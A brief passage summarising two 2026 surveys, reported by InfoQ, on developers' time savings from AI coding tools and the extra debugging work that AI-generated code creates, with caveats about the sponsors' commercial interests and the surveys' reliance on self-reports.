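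In a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, the share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) adds that engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. The fall in reported savings may have other causes, such as a different group of respondents or higher expectations of what counts as a saving.

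InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes another survey, which found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools that find the causes of bugs, so it benefits if companies believe this. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of how they spend their time, and neither separates the hours lost to invented functions from those lost to ordinary bugs.
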